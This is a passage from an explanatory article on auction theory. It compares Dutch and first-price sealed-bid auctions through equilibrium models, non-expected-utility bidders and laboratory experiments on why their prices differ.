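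A company with a signal of 0.6 revises its estimate of the field during the Dutch auction. Before the sale, it expects the rival's half to be worth 0.5, which makes the field worth 1.1. By the time the clock reaches 0.6, it knows the rival's half is worth at most 0.6 and expects 0.3, so its estimate has fallen to 0.9. A sealed bidder has to make the same correction in advance, because a bid of 0.6 wins only if the rival's signal is below 0.6, and the field is then worth 0.9 on average. Bidders who don't make this correction may pay too much, a mistake known as the *winner's curse*. Milgrom and Weber report that petroleum engineers blamed it for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

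Milgrom and Weber give a formula for first-price bids that covers this case. It averages what the object would be worth to a bidder who tied with the strongest rival, over the signals at which the rival would lose. In the oil example, the field would be worth 2a if both signals were a. The average of 2a over all signals from 0 to x is x, which is the bid found above.

### Why the English auction is different

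With a third bidder, the English and second-price auctions are no longer equivalent. Suppose three companies each survey a third of the field, and its value is the sum of their three signals, each uniform from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each company now bids five-thirds of its signal in a first-price auction and two and a half times its signal in a second-price auction.

In an English auction, the company with the lowest signal drops out when the price reaches three times that signal. The others can work out the signal from the price, and the next company drops out at twice its own signal plus the one it has just learned. Suppose the highest signals are 0.6 and 0.5:

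| Lowest signal | Value of the field | Dutch | First-price | Second-price | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.40 |

The lowest signal affects the price only in the English auction, because that is the only format in which the other companies learn it before they have to decide. The English and second-price auctions still earn the same on average in this example, but only because the signals are independent.

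An English auction in which bidders couldn't see each other drop out would be equivalent to a second-price auction. Milgrom proves this for a "simplified" version in which bidders see only the current price, and his proof is almost word for word the one for the Dutch auction. Milgrom and Weber point out that the equivalence also holds with only two bidders, because the first dropout then ends the sale. The extra plans in an ordinary English auction let bidders learn about the object, as here, but Milgrom notes that bidders can also use them to enforce a collusive agreement or deplete a competitor's budget.

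### Students bidding for an object of unknown value

The theory assumes that bidders in a sealed-bid auction adjust for the information they would have gained by watching the clock in a Dutch auction. In *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) tested whether people do this. They believe theirs was the first experiment on a Dutch auction with a common value.

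In the experiment, 337 students bid in groups of six for an object worth between 25 and 225 tokens. Each student saw a signal that could be up to 24 tokens too high or too low (12 in two of the sessions). Some students submitted sealed bids, some faced an ordinary Dutch clock, and the rest faced a silent clock, which ran until everyone had pressed and only then showed who had won. The three formats are strategically equivalent. A student with the highest of the six signals should expect the object to be worth about 17 tokens less than the signal, and in equilibrium almost everyone bids about 24 tokens below their signal.

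| | Dutch clock | Silent clock | Sealed bids | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's discount, as a share of the largest possible error | 49% | 33% | 36% | about 100% |
| Winner's average profit, in tokens | −2.38 | −7.04 | −5.74 | +6.48 |
| Students bankrupt by the end | 26% | 40% | 38% | |

Winners overpaid in all three formats, but by much less on the Dutch clock. Levin and colleagues attribute the difference to students seeing that nobody else has pressed, which suggests that the other signals are probably lower. The clock's movement cannot explain it, since students with a silent clock bid much as the sealed bidders did. When they repeated the experiment with affiliated private values, where there is no winner's curse, Levin and colleagues found no difference between the formats.

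By the last five of the thirty rounds, the discounts in the three formats had become similar. This was partly because students had learned, but also because those who bid too much went bankrupt and left, which happened faster in the silent and sealed auctions.

In this experiment, the same plans would still have led to the same results in both formats, but students chose different plans for each. The information from the clock is redundant only for a bidder who has already allowed for it, and most of these students had not. Levin and colleagues conclude that a seller who wants revenue should prefer sealed bids to a Dutch clock, unless buyers' losses and bankruptcies are a problem.

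### What the equivalence needs

The table compares strategic equivalence with three results that need stronger assumptions. "Yes" means the result can fail without the assumption. Symmetry means the bidders' values or signals follow the same distribution and the bidders have the same attitude to risk. Efficiency means the object goes to a bidder who values it most.

| Assumption | Strategic equivalence of Dutch and first-price | Bid formula (N − 1)v/N | Equal average revenue in all four formats | Efficiency of Dutch and first-price |
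|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence | No | Yes | Yes | No, if values are affiliated |
| Private values | No | Yes | No, if signals are independent | No, if the value is the same for everyone |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column does not mean that the equivalence holds unconditionally. It has requirements of its own, and most of them concern how the sale is run:

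- There is one object. If the clock keeps falling to sell a second piano, the remaining bidders have seen the first one go and can change their plans.
- The bidders and the possible prices are the same. A sealed bid of 60.50 has no match on a clock that moves in whole dollars, and a bid of 200 has none on a clock that starts at 150. Bidders who can count their rivals in a saleroom but not in a postal sale also face two different problems.
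- No news arrives before the sale except that nobody has bought yet. An expert's appraisal can come before either auction, but not while the clock is running. Bidders must not collect information of their own during the sale either, though they may want to if finding out what the object is worth costs money.
- Bidders care only about who wins and at what price. Milgrom makes this an explicit condition of his theorem. It fails if waiting is costly, and it can fail if bidders care about secrecy. *Private From Whom?* (2025) notes that the auctioneer learns more from sealed bids, while the bidders learn more from a falling price.
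- Bidders rank their options by expected utility. Otherwise they may want to abandon a plan halfway down the clock.
- The seller keeps to the rules. A dishonest seller can leak sealed bids but has no bids to leak in a Dutch auction, and *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) describes a Dutch procedure that is proof against leaks.

### Recognising that the two auctions match

A bidder may know how to bid in one format but not in the other. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, study when this knowledge carries over. They describe a bidder's understanding as a set of comparisons between ways of playing. Ada may know, for instance, that a sealed bid of 40 serves her better than one of 45. On a clock that starts at 100 and falls by a dollar a second, pressing after 60 seconds gives the same result as bidding 40, and pressing after 55 gives the same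 result as bidding 45. Pressing after 60 seconds must therefore serve her better, but she may not realise this.

Their theorem assumes that an equilibrium of one format is *common knowledge*, meaning that all the bidders know it, know that the others know it, and so on. If it is also common knowledge that they all reason from the match between bids and stopping times, the corresponding equilibrium of the other format becomes common knowledge too. This holds however the bidders came to understand the first format.

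A seller who switches formats therefore does not have to teach anyone how to bid. The seller only has to explain that pressing the button at 40 has the same effect as a sealed bid of 40, which is much simpler than explaining how far below value to bid. The theorem assumes that bidders accept and use this explanation, and does not imply that they would notice the equivalence on their own.

Some evidence suggests that such explanations work. Feffer and Tokarski cite a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which bidders in sealed second-price auctions did substantially better when told that a rising clock would run afterwards and that their bids would serve as their dropout prices. No explanation of this kind can show a bidder that a first-price auction is equivalent to a second-price auction, because Feffer and Tokarski prove that the two do not match even if one may relabel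 the bidders' values as well as their bids.

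## Bidders who violate expected utility theory

### A plan that changes while the clock runs

Suppose a used tractor is worth 10,000 dollars to Ada, and she is choosing between two sealed bids. A bid of 7,000 would give her a 0.25 probability of gaining 3,000. A bid of 6,000 would give her a 0.20 probability of gaining 4,000. Many people prefer the second gamble, because the chances are nearly the same and the gain is a third larger. If Ada shares this preference, she bids 6,000.

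In a Dutch auction against the same rivals, the clock has a 25% chance of reaching 7,000 with the tractor unsold. If it does, Ada can press and gain 3,000 for certain, or wait for 6,000 and gain 4,000 with probability 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. Many people who preferred the low bid now take the sure gain.

| | Price of 7,000 | Price of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
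| Clock at 7,000 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 |

This reversal is called the *common-ratio effect* because multiplying both chances by the same number changes the choice. It is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In *Preferences and Decision Support in Competitive Bidding* (2017), Fugger, Gillen and colleagues call it empirically very robust and note that most of the subjects in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 study showed it.

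Expected utility theory forbids the reversal. Let u be Ada's utility from a gain of money, with u(0) = 0. If she prefers the low sealed bid, then

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000),

so u(4,000) is more than 1.25 times u(3,000). If she takes the sure gain on the clock, then

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000),

so u(4,000) is less than 1.25 times u(3,000). No utility function satisfies both. Ada's caution cannot explain her choices either, because a cautious expected-utility bidder would take the 3,000 in both rows of the table.

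She breaks the *independence axiom*, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome, here a 75% chance of getting nothing.

A small change to the theory can produce both choices. Suppose Ada multiplies each gain by q/(2 − q) instead of by its probability q. The high sealed bid then scores 429 and the low one 444, so she bids low. In the Dutch auction, the sure gain scores 3,000 and waiting scores 2,667, so she stops the clock.

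### Karni's objection and the reply to it

Karni (1988), in *On the equivalence between descending bid auctions and first price sealed bid*, proved that bidding the same price in both formats, maximising expected utility, and bidding in a dynamically consistent way each imply the other two. A *dynamically consistent* bidder still wants to follow her plan when the time comes to act on it. Ada is not dynamically consistent, because she starts the Dutch auction planning to wait for 6,000 but changes her mind at 7,000. Grimm and Schmidt (2000), in *Equilibrium Bidding without the Independence Axiom*, gave a simple graphical proof that the equivalence holds if and only if bidders satisfy the independence axiom.

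Karni concluded that the two auctions are not the same game, because the same strategies lead to different payoffs in each.

One can reply that Milgrom and Weber's proof matches plans to outcomes, not to payoffs, and that Ada's change of mind does not break this match. If she sticks to her plan, she stops the clock at 6,000, the amount of her sealed bid. If she stops it at 7,000, she has switched to another plan, which matches a sealed bid of 7,000.

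Both sides can accept that matching plans produce the same winner and price, and that Ada may press early. They disagree about when a bidder evaluates a plan. If Ada evaluates each plan once, before the sale, she has no reason to rank plans differently in the two formats, because matching plans offer her the same chances of the same gains. Karni's bidder re-evaluates the rest of the plan at every price, and may come to rank the options differently.

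Karni's result therefore does not contradict strategic equivalence if the term refers only to winners and prices. It does undermine LibreTexts' inference that the two auctions have the same equilibria because they have the same strategies and outcomes. That inference is valid only if bidders carry out their plans.

A bidder can violate expected utility theory and still follow her plan. When the clock reaches 7,000, Ada could take into account the risk she already accepted of losing the tractor at a higher price, treat her choice as still between the two original gambles, and wait. Karni's result excludes such a bidder, so it must assume that people consider only what can still happen (*consequentialism*). *Robust Bidding and Revenue in Descending Price Auctions* (Auster and Kellner, 2019) cites experimental evidence that people who dislike unknown odds tend to keep consequentialism and give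 up dynamic consistency. That evidence favours Karni's description of behaviour, though it concerns unknown odds and Ada knows hers.

### Which auction earns more from Allais bidders

*First-price auctions, Dutch auctions, and buy-it-now prices with Allais paradox bidders* (Nakajima, 2011) derives the equilibrium when every bidder has preferences like Ada's. The bidders have independent private values from the same distribution. Nakajima assumes that if a bidder prefers a higher price with a better chance of winning to a lower price with a worse chance, then bidders with higher values do too. A bidder with this preference must also keep it when both chances are multiplied by the same number above one. Both expected utility and the common-ratio effect satisfy this second condition.

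The solution uses a measure of caution, φ(b, q). If a bidder who pays b on winning has a chance q of winning, and that chance falls by 1% of itself, then the price must fall by 1% of φ to compensate. Writing F(v) again for the probability that every rival's value is below v, and f(v) for its density, the equilibrium bids rise with value at the rates

first-price: b′(v) = φ(b, F(v)) × f(v)/F(v)

Dutch: d′(v) = φ(d, 1) × f(v)/F(v).

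The only difference is the chance of winning inside φ. A sealed bidder with value v expects to win with probability F(v), while a Dutch bidder who is about to press is certain to win. For an expected-utility bidder, φ does not depend on that chance, so the two bids are the same. Allais bidders are more cautious when they are more likely to win, so they bid more in the Dutch auction.

Under Ada's weighting rule, with three bidders whose values are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the Dutch stopping price is four-fifths of the bidder's value. The table compares this rule with expected utility and with a rule that has the opposite effect.

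| Weight on a gain with probability q | First-price bid at value 0.6 | Dutch stopping price at value 0.6 | Average first-price revenue | Average Dutch revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (risk-neutral expected utility) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| q/(2 − q) (Allais) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2q/(1 + q) (reverse Allais) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The Allais bidder with a value of 0.6 does not plan to stop at 0.48 from the start. If the rivals stop at four-fifths of their values, the bidder's preferred stopping price moves up as the clock moves down:

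| Price on the clock | Stopping price the bidder would now choose |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 |

Nakajima's bidders are *sophisticated*, meaning that they foresee such changes of mind and allow for them, whereas *naive* bidders do not. Both kinds stop at 0.48 in the example above, but they can behave differently in other cases. Suppose the clock shows 3 dollars, and a bidder would most like to wait for 1 dollar, would next prefer to buy now, and would least like to wait for 2 dollars, but would buy at 2 dollars if the price got there. A naive bidder waits, intending to buy at 1 dollar, and ends up paying 2. A sophisticated bidder foresees that waiting would lead to buying at 2 dollars, and so buys at 3.

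Nakajima found that the Dutch auction brings the seller at least as much revenue as the first-price auction, whatever the bidders' values. If the bidders are also risk averse, the Dutch auction earns more on average than the English auction.

The same effect can appear in a sealed-bid sale if the seller first offers a buy-it-now price. When nobody accepts it, the bidders learn that their rivals' values are not very high. Their own chances of winning have improved, so Allais bidders bid more than they would have without the offer. Nakajima shows that a buy-it-now price slightly below the highest first-price bid increases revenue from such bidders but normally reduces revenue from expected-utility bidders, because the object may not go to the bidder with the highest value.

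Robert Weber, Milgrom's co-author, had already studied the opposite pattern in *The Allais Paradox, Dutch auctions, and alpha-utility theory* (1982), which considered a particular class of reverse Allais preferences. Bidders with these preferences become less cautious as winning becomes more likely, so they let the clock run further than they had planned. According to Nakajima, Weber showed that the first-price auction then raises more revenue than the Dutch auction, as in the last row of the revenue table. Weber implicitly treated the bidders as naive.

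Weber's ranking, unlike Nakajima's, fits the earliest laboratory results, in which first-price auctions earned more than Dutch ones. Auster and Kellner suggest that the reverse pattern may be more relevant when stakes are small. Nakajima points out that if the clock is fast, Allais bidders may have no time to reconsider and may follow their original plans, which would make the two auctions almost the same.

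A Dutch auction might also earn more because bidders dislike waiting. Nakajima proposes varying the value of the object to tell the two explanations apart. If bidders stop early to save time, the revenue gap should vanish as the object's value rises. If they stop early because they prefer certainty, the gap should remain as long as they have that preference.

### Bidders who plan for the worst case

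Ada knew her chances of winning. Bidders who do not know how their rivals' values are distributed may have several distributions in mind and judge each bid by the one that gives the lowest expected gain. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. Auster and Kellner studied it with two bidders whose private values are independent. As the price falls, each bidder updates every distribution by Bayes' rule and looks for the worst one again. The bidders are sophisticated, as in Nakajima's model.

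Suppose Ada's value is 0.6 and she considers two possible distributions for Ben's value between 0 and 1, one uniform and the other clustered around 0.5 with density 6x(1 − x).

| | Even spread | Clustered | Worst case for Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale: chance that Ben's value is below 0.6 | 60% | 65% | Even spread |
| Once the clock has ruled out values above 0.6: chance that it is below 0.5 | 83% | 77% | Clustered |

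When Ada chooses a sealed bid, she worries that Ben's value may be high, which is more likely if values are evenly spread. In the Dutch auction, the falling price eventually rules out a high value. She then worries that Ben will stop the auction if she waits a little longer, which is more likely if values are clustered. Her worst case has changed, so waiting looks less attractive than it did at the start.

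Auster and Kellner measure the risk of waiting by the *reversed hazard rate*, f(x)/F(x), which also appears in Nakajima's formulas. It is the rate at which the chance of winning falls as the bidder waits. At a value of 0.6, it is 1.67 for the even spread and 2.22 for the clustered distribution. Ada uses the higher figure when she decides whether to press.

To solve the model, Auster and Kellner construct an artificial distribution whose ratio at each value equals the highest ratio among the distributions under consideration. In the Dutch auction, bidders behave like expected-utility bidders who believe that values follow this artificial distribution. In the first-price auction, they behave as if the probability that a rival's value is below x were the lowest that any of the distributions under consideration allows. In the example, Ada stops the clock at 0.367 but submits a sealed bid of 0.352.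 If she were sure that values were evenly spread, she would bid 0.30 in both auctions.

The Dutch auction therefore earns at least as much as the first-price auction, which earns more than the other two formats. The Dutch and first-price auctions earn the same if one distribution always has the highest ratio, which is often the case when bidders are unsure only about the average value. Uncertainty about the spread of values typically makes the Dutch auction earn strictly more. The seller's best minimum price is also no higher in a Dutch auction than in a first-price one, because excluding bidders costs the seller more when they bid more.

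This ranking depends on how bidders update. Under another rule, they discard any distribution that would make them stop the auction earlier than they planned, which restores dynamic consistency and makes the two auctions equivalent again. Auster and Kellner find this rule hard to defend as a response to information, because two bidders with different values would discard different distributions after seeing the same fall in price.

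Subir Bose and Arup Daripa reached a more extreme result in 2009. In their model, the seller secretly approaches two bidders in random order at each price. At every step, the bidders are worried enough to consider a distribution in which waiting carries at least some fixed chance of losing the object. If the seller makes each price cut small enough, the saving is never worth that risk. Bidders then buy almost as soon as the price falls below their value, and the seller captures nearly all the gain from trade.

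### Bidders who come to expect the prize

Balzer, Rosato and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Dutch vs. first-price auctions with expectations-based loss-averse bidders*, attribute early stopping to disappointment. Their bidders have independent private values. They compare what they get with what they expected, and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A bidder who expects to win becomes attached to the object and will pay more to avoid losing it. As the clock approaches the planned stopping price, the bidder becomes nearly certain of winning, so the attachment is stronger than it was before the sale.

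Suppose an unexpected win adds 20% of the object's value to a bidder's satisfaction, an unexpected loss takes away 40%, and the bidder has no such feelings about money. With three bidders and values uniform from 0 to 1, a bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.50 in the first-price auction and stops the clock at 0.56 in the Dutch auction. Without these feelings, the bidder would bid 0.40 in both auctions.

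The Dutch auction raises the most revenue on average, followed by the first-price and second-price auctions, which raise the same amount, and then the English auction. Bidders still in an English auction become less hopeful as the price rises, which weakens their attachment to the item.

Balzer and colleagues show that these bidders would be worse off in the Dutch auction even if the bids were the same in both formats. As the price falls, they become more hopeful but risk losing the item to somebody else, and they dislike such swings. Bidders with low values would like to commit in advance to a lower stopping price. A website could let them do this by taking their price beforehand and buying for them when the auction reaches it, which would effectively turn the sale into a first-price auction. Balzer and colleagues knew of only one Dutch auction site that offered this, Pricefalls, which called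 the feature "buy if it hits". Sellers have little reason to offer it, because it would reduce their revenue.

The ranking depends on which plan bidders follow. A loss-averse bidder in a Dutch auction may have several plans, each worth following once the bidder expects to follow it. Balzer and colleagues assume that bidders coordinate on the one that is best for them before the sale. Fugger and colleagues assume that bidders compare overall profit with expected profit, instead of treating the object and the money separately, and find that no general ranking is possible.

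### Testing preferences against difficulty

Fugger and colleagues tested whether unusual preferences explain the difference between the formats. They measured 82 people's risk aversion, loss aversion and susceptibility to the common-ratio effect. A week later, each person took part in 18 first-price and 18 Dutch auctions against a computer. The computer's bid or stopping price was equally likely to be any whole number of euros from 0 to 21. All rounds of a given format lasted equally long, so stopping the clock early saved no time.

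Some participants saw only the profit they would make at each price. A second group also saw their chance of winning or, in the Dutch auction, of being offered the next price. A third group saw their expected profit as well.

| Information | Average winning first-price bid, in euros | Average winning Dutch bid, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 15.87 | 13.33 |
| Profit and chances | 14.57 | 13.86 |
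| Profit, chances and expected profit | 14.93 | 15.01 |

When bidders were not shown the odds, they bid less in the Dutch auction, the opposite of what Nakajima's model predicts. Displaying the odds left no statistically significant gap. If preferences had caused the gap, displaying the odds should not have removed it. Individual loss aversion and susceptibility to the common-ratio effect did not explain the difference between formats either. Fugger and colleagues conclude that the two auctions differ in how hard it is to work out a good bid.

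The experiment does not rule out Ada's reversal in other sales. Her preference for certainty affects the price only if pressing the button guarantees her the object. Fugger and colleagues ensured this by randomly choosing, before each offer, whom to ask first. They note that many Dutch auctions instead use a lottery to break ties, which makes even an immediate purchase risky and removes the premium for certainty.

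## The first laboratory tests

A seller sees only prices, so if a Dutch auction and a first-price auction bring in different amounts, the cause may be the format or the bidders' values. In a laboratory, economists can rule out the second explanation by setting the values themselves. Vernon Smith, an economist at the University of Arizona, explained the method in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). The experimenter privately tells each participant how much they will receive for a fictitious item if they win it, and the winner keeps the difference between that sum and the price. As long as people prefer more money to less, the item is worth that sum to them. Smith also warned that people may enjoy or dislike bidding itself, and that the experimenter cannot observe how much. This warning soon became relevant to Dutch auctions.

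### Lower prices on the clock

In *Incentives and Behavior in English, Dutch and Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Coppinger, Smith and Titus (1980) compared the four standard auctions. Bidders earned cash, and their values were assigned by several procedures. The average and spread of prices in the Dutch, English and second-price auctions were consistent with Vickrey's predictions, but first-price bidders departed considerably from his equilibrium. Coppinger and colleagues concluded that the English and second-price auctions seemed to be equivalent in practice, but the Dutch and first-price auctions might not be.

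Cox, Roberson and Smith (1982), in *Theory and Behavior of Single Object Auctions*, tested the same four formats. EconPort's *Dutch Auction and First-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, describes one of the designs. A computer gave each buyer a resale value between 10 cents and $16.90, in steps of 40 cents, with every value equally likely. Sealed bids also had to be in 40-cent steps. The Dutch clock started at $17.70 and fell by 40 cents every two seconds. A buyer with a value of $10.10 who stopped the clock at $8.50 earned $1.60.

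Katok and Kwasnica (2002) report in *Time is Money* that the clocks in these early studies fell by 1.5% to 4% of the highest possible value every two seconds, and that the speed varied with the number of bidders. This makes it hard to separate the effects of group size and clock speed on Dutch prices.

In both studies, items sold for about 5% more in first-price auctions than in Dutch auctions, and the difference appeared in groups of different sizes. EconPort describes the difference in the 1982 study as statistically significant. For an item that sells for 10 dollars in a Dutch auction, a 5% difference is only 50 cents, little more than one tick of the clock.

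Risk aversion can't explain the gap, because a cautious bidder should raise the sealed bid and the stopping price equally. Kagel and Levin (2008), in *Auctions*, therefore consider the equivalence a more robust test of theory than equal revenue across all four formats, since an experimenter can assign bidders' values but not their attitudes to risk.

### Suspense

Cox, Roberson and Smith offered two explanations. The first came from participants, some of whom said afterwards that they enjoyed the Dutch clock much more because of the "suspense of waiting". A bidder who enjoys the wait has a reason to prolong it, even at some risk of losing the item.

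Katok and Kwasnica restate the idea in symbols. If the sale ends at time t, a bidder with value v who buys at price b gets

v − b + a(t),

and a losing bidder gets a(t), where a(t) is the enjoyment up to that moment. In a sealed-bid auction, no bid changes how long the sale lasts, so enjoyment does not affect the best bid.

In Vickrey's simplest case, a bidder on the clock stops at the price p where (v − p)(N − 1)/p = 1, because the expected loss from waiting then equals the saving. Now suppose the suspense is worth s dollars for each dollar by which the price falls. Waiting for the price to fall by a small amount d brings a benefit of d + sd instead of d, so the condition becomes

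(v − p)(N − 1)/p = 1 + s,

which gives

p = (N − 1)v/(N + s).

The stopping price therefore falls as s rises. With three bidders and a value of 0.6, the bidder stops at 0.40 if s is zero and at 0.38 if s is 0.16, a gap of 5%, as in the laboratory. On a clock that falls by 40 cents every two seconds, an s of 0.16 means that the bidder gets about six cents' worth of enjoyment from each tick.

### Misjudged risk

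The second explanation is that bidders violate Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. The risk that a rival will press next grows as the clock falls, and a bidder who does not notice this will wait too long.

Suppose two rivals plan to stop at two-thirds of their values. Before the sale, each rival's stopping price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.67, so there is about a 3% chance that one of them will stop in any given interval of 0.01. By the time the clock reaches 0.40, the chance for the next interval has risen to 5%. The table is for a bidder with a value of 0.6, who saves 0.010 by waiting for the price to fall by another 0.01.

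| Price on the clock | Gain from pressing now | True risk of waiting | Expected loss | Risk without updating | Expected loss without updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.0% | 0.004 | 3.0% | 0.003 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 5.0% | 0.010 | 3.0% | 0.006 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.7% | 0.020 | 3.0% | 0.009 |
| 0.27 | 0.33 | 7.4% | 0.024 | 3.0% | 0.010 |

A bidder who assesses the risk correctly stops at 0.40, while one who never updates it waits until about 0.27. The second bidder waits too long because they know that pressing now is certain to win but judge the risk of waiting by its level before the sale. Using the pre-sale chances for both options would also lead to 0.40.

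A complete failure to update would lower the price by a third, far more than the laboratory gap. A partial failure fits better. If a bidder perceives only a share m of the true risk, the stopping condition is

m(v − p)(N − 1)/p = 1,

and the stopping price is

p = m(N − 1)v/[1 + m(N − 1)].

If three bidders each underestimate the risk by about a seventh (m = 0.86), the price falls from 0.40 to 0.38, which would produce the 5% gap.

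Neither formula explains why, in the 1982 data, the bidder with the highest value won 88% of the first-price auctions but only 80% of the Dutch ones. If every bidder had the same s or the same m, all stopping prices would fall by the same proportion and the bidder with the highest value would still win. Bidders in the Dutch auctions probably also differed more from one another, either in how much they enjoyed waiting or in how badly they judged the odds. Some may simply have pressed a tick too early or too late.

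### Tripling the money

Cox, Smith and Walker (1983), in *A Test that Discriminates Between Two Models of the Dutch-First Auction Non-Isomorphism*, found a way to separate the two explanations by comparing pairs of groups and paying one group in each pair three times as much as the other for the same results.

If suspense is worth a fixed amount of money, tripling the payoffs makes it a third as important. The condition becomes

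3(v − p)(N − 1)/p = 3 + s,

which is the old condition with s/3 in place of s. If bidders misjudge the risk, tripling multiplies both the expected loss and the saving by three, and the stopping price stays the same. For the bidders in the examples above, the predictions are:

| Explanation | Gap with normal payoffs | Gap with tripled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspense, with s = 0.16 | 5% | just under 2% |
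| Misjudged risk, with m = 0.86 | 5% | 5% |

Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect, and Cox, Smith and Walker rejected the suspense model. EconPort concludes that the result supports the miscalculation model.

That support is indirect, because the experiment compared prices under two pay scales and did not measure what bidders believed about their chances. It counts against suspense with a fixed money value, but waiting may be more exciting when more money is at stake. If the thrill also triples, neither s nor the gap changes. The experiment also does not rule out the reverse Allais preferences that Weber studied, at least in the simple version that multiplies each gain by a weight depending on its probability. Tripling every gain leaves such a bidder's choice unchanged, and these preferences also make the Dutch price lower than the first-price one.

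The predicted change is also small, about 3% of the price in the example, so an insignificant result is weaker evidence against the suspense model than it would be if the model had predicted a large drop.

Levin and colleagues later measured people's reasoning more directly, using decisions about coloured cards to score participants separately on Bayesian updating and on reasoning that involves no probabilities. Both skills helped people bid better for an object of unknown value. However, the researchers found no gap between the two auction formats when values were private.

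### Errors in sealed bids

In the 1980 experiment, the Dutch auction fitted Vickrey's predictions but the first-price auction did not. Both explanations from 1982 assume that bidding departs from the theory in the Dutch auction, but a 5% gap could equally arise because sealed bids are too high.

Kagel and Levin's survey describes a 2003 experiment by Dorsey and Razzolini. Each participant bid in first-price auctions against three simulated buyers who followed the risk-neutral equilibrium, and also chose among lotteries with the same odds and prizes as the possible bids. For values in the lower three-quarters of the range, average bids and lottery choices matched. For higher values, people bid more in the auction than their lottery choices implied. When Dorsey and Razzolini told bidders their chances of winning, the difference disappeared. Bidders with high values, who are the most likely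 to win and set the price, had apparently bid more because they misjudged their odds.

The 2017 experiment by Fugger and colleagues suggests that bidders make errors in both auction formats. When they displayed the odds, about 70% of the change in the gap came from lower first-price bids and the rest from higher Dutch bids.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, note that experimenters have found higher revenue in second-price auctions than in English ones, just as they found higher revenue in first-price auctions than in Dutch ones. Enjoyment of the clock cannot easily explain both results, because a bidder who wants to prolong the suspense in an English auction stays in longer, which would push the price up. Kagel and Levin think people overbid in second-price auctions partly because it is not obvious that bidding one's value is best, and partly because overbidding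 seldom costs them anything. Cox, Roberson and Smith had not seen this overbidding because they did not allow bids above value.

Regret is another possible explanation. A losing bidder may regret not bidding more, and a winner may regret paying more than necessary. Filiz and Ozbay tested this in 2007 with four-bidder first-price auctions, in which the risk-neutral equilibrium bid is 75% of a bidder's value. According to Kagel and Levin's survey, people bid about 79% of their value when they expected to learn nothing about other bids, 77% when the winner would learn the second-highest bid, and 87% when losers would learn the winning bid. A similar experiment by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok found no effect from telling losers the winning bid.

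If bidders anticipate regret, Dutch prices should be at least as high as first-price ones, but the early laboratory tests found them lower. Losers in a Dutch auction always see the price at which the item sold, while the winner never learns how much longer it would have been safe to wait. A Dutch bidder can therefore anticipate a loser's regret, which raises bids, but not a winner's regret, which lowers them.

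### Changing how the auction looks

If bidders find one format harder to understand, how the experimenter presents it may matter. In 2007 Turocy, Watson and Battalio designed screens that made the Dutch and first-price auctions look as similar as possible. They also ran more auctions than earlier experimenters to see whether any effect of presentation would wear off. The difference between the formats persisted. To investigate it further, they added a silent clock, which ran to the lowest price without revealing whether anyone had already bid. Levin and colleagues later used a similar clock for an object of unknown value.

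Cox and James (2012), in *Clocks and Trees*, changed the display more drastically. They compared the Dutch auction with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money or pass. The pot grows with each pass, but the other player may then take the larger share. A Dutch bidder faces a similar choice between taking a gain now and waiting for a larger one that a rival may take first.

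Experimenters had usually shown the centipede game as a tree, a diagram in which each branching point is one decision, and the Dutch auction as a clock. Cox and James swapped the two formats. In theory, a centipede player should take the money at the first opportunity, because each player expects the other to take it at the next one. People who saw a tree had not done this, but those who saw a clock played as theory predicts. Bidders in Dutch auctions shown as a tree bid close to the risk-neutral equilibrium, which earlier bidders had not done with a clock.

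In a 2010 working paper, Cox and James separated three features of such games: the display, the order of moves, and what players know. Exchanging some of these features between the centipede game and the Dutch auction let them create new pairs of theoretically equivalent games and compare how people played them.

Their result also makes it harder to explain high bids by risk aversion alone. A bidder should be equally risk-averse whether the auction is shown as a tree or a clock. If changing the display brings bids close to the risk-neutral level, at least some of the apparent risk aversion came from the original display.

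In a more recent experiment, reported in *Auctions in near-continuous time*, Deck and Wilson (2020) let participants adjust an on-screen curve that set their bid for each possible value, and gave them extensive feedback. Under these conditions, the gap between the Dutch and first-price auctions disappeared, and people also behaved alike in the English and second-price auctions. Prices were still higher in the Dutch and first-price auctions than in the other two. The curves suggested that this was because people were choosing the best response to the prices they had observed, not because of risk aversion, which is how economists often explain the difference.

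The curve requires a participant to give a complete plan, and the equivalence theorem also compares complete plans. Deck and Wilson's result suggests that people can arrive at matching plans when they have to state them in full and can see how the plans perform. It is weaker evidence about people who decide from moment to moment while a price falls.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the clock*, similarly used three intermediate formats to break down the difference between second-price and English auctions. Having participants bid while the clock ran, instead of beforehand, had no significant effect on behaviour. Showing the clock after sealed bidding, which Feffer and Tokarski cite, had a highly significant effect, as did letting bidders know when others dropped out, although in theory neither should matter. The experiment did not include Dutch auctions,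 but it is another example of presentation affecting behaviour as much as the rules do.

### What a price gap can refute

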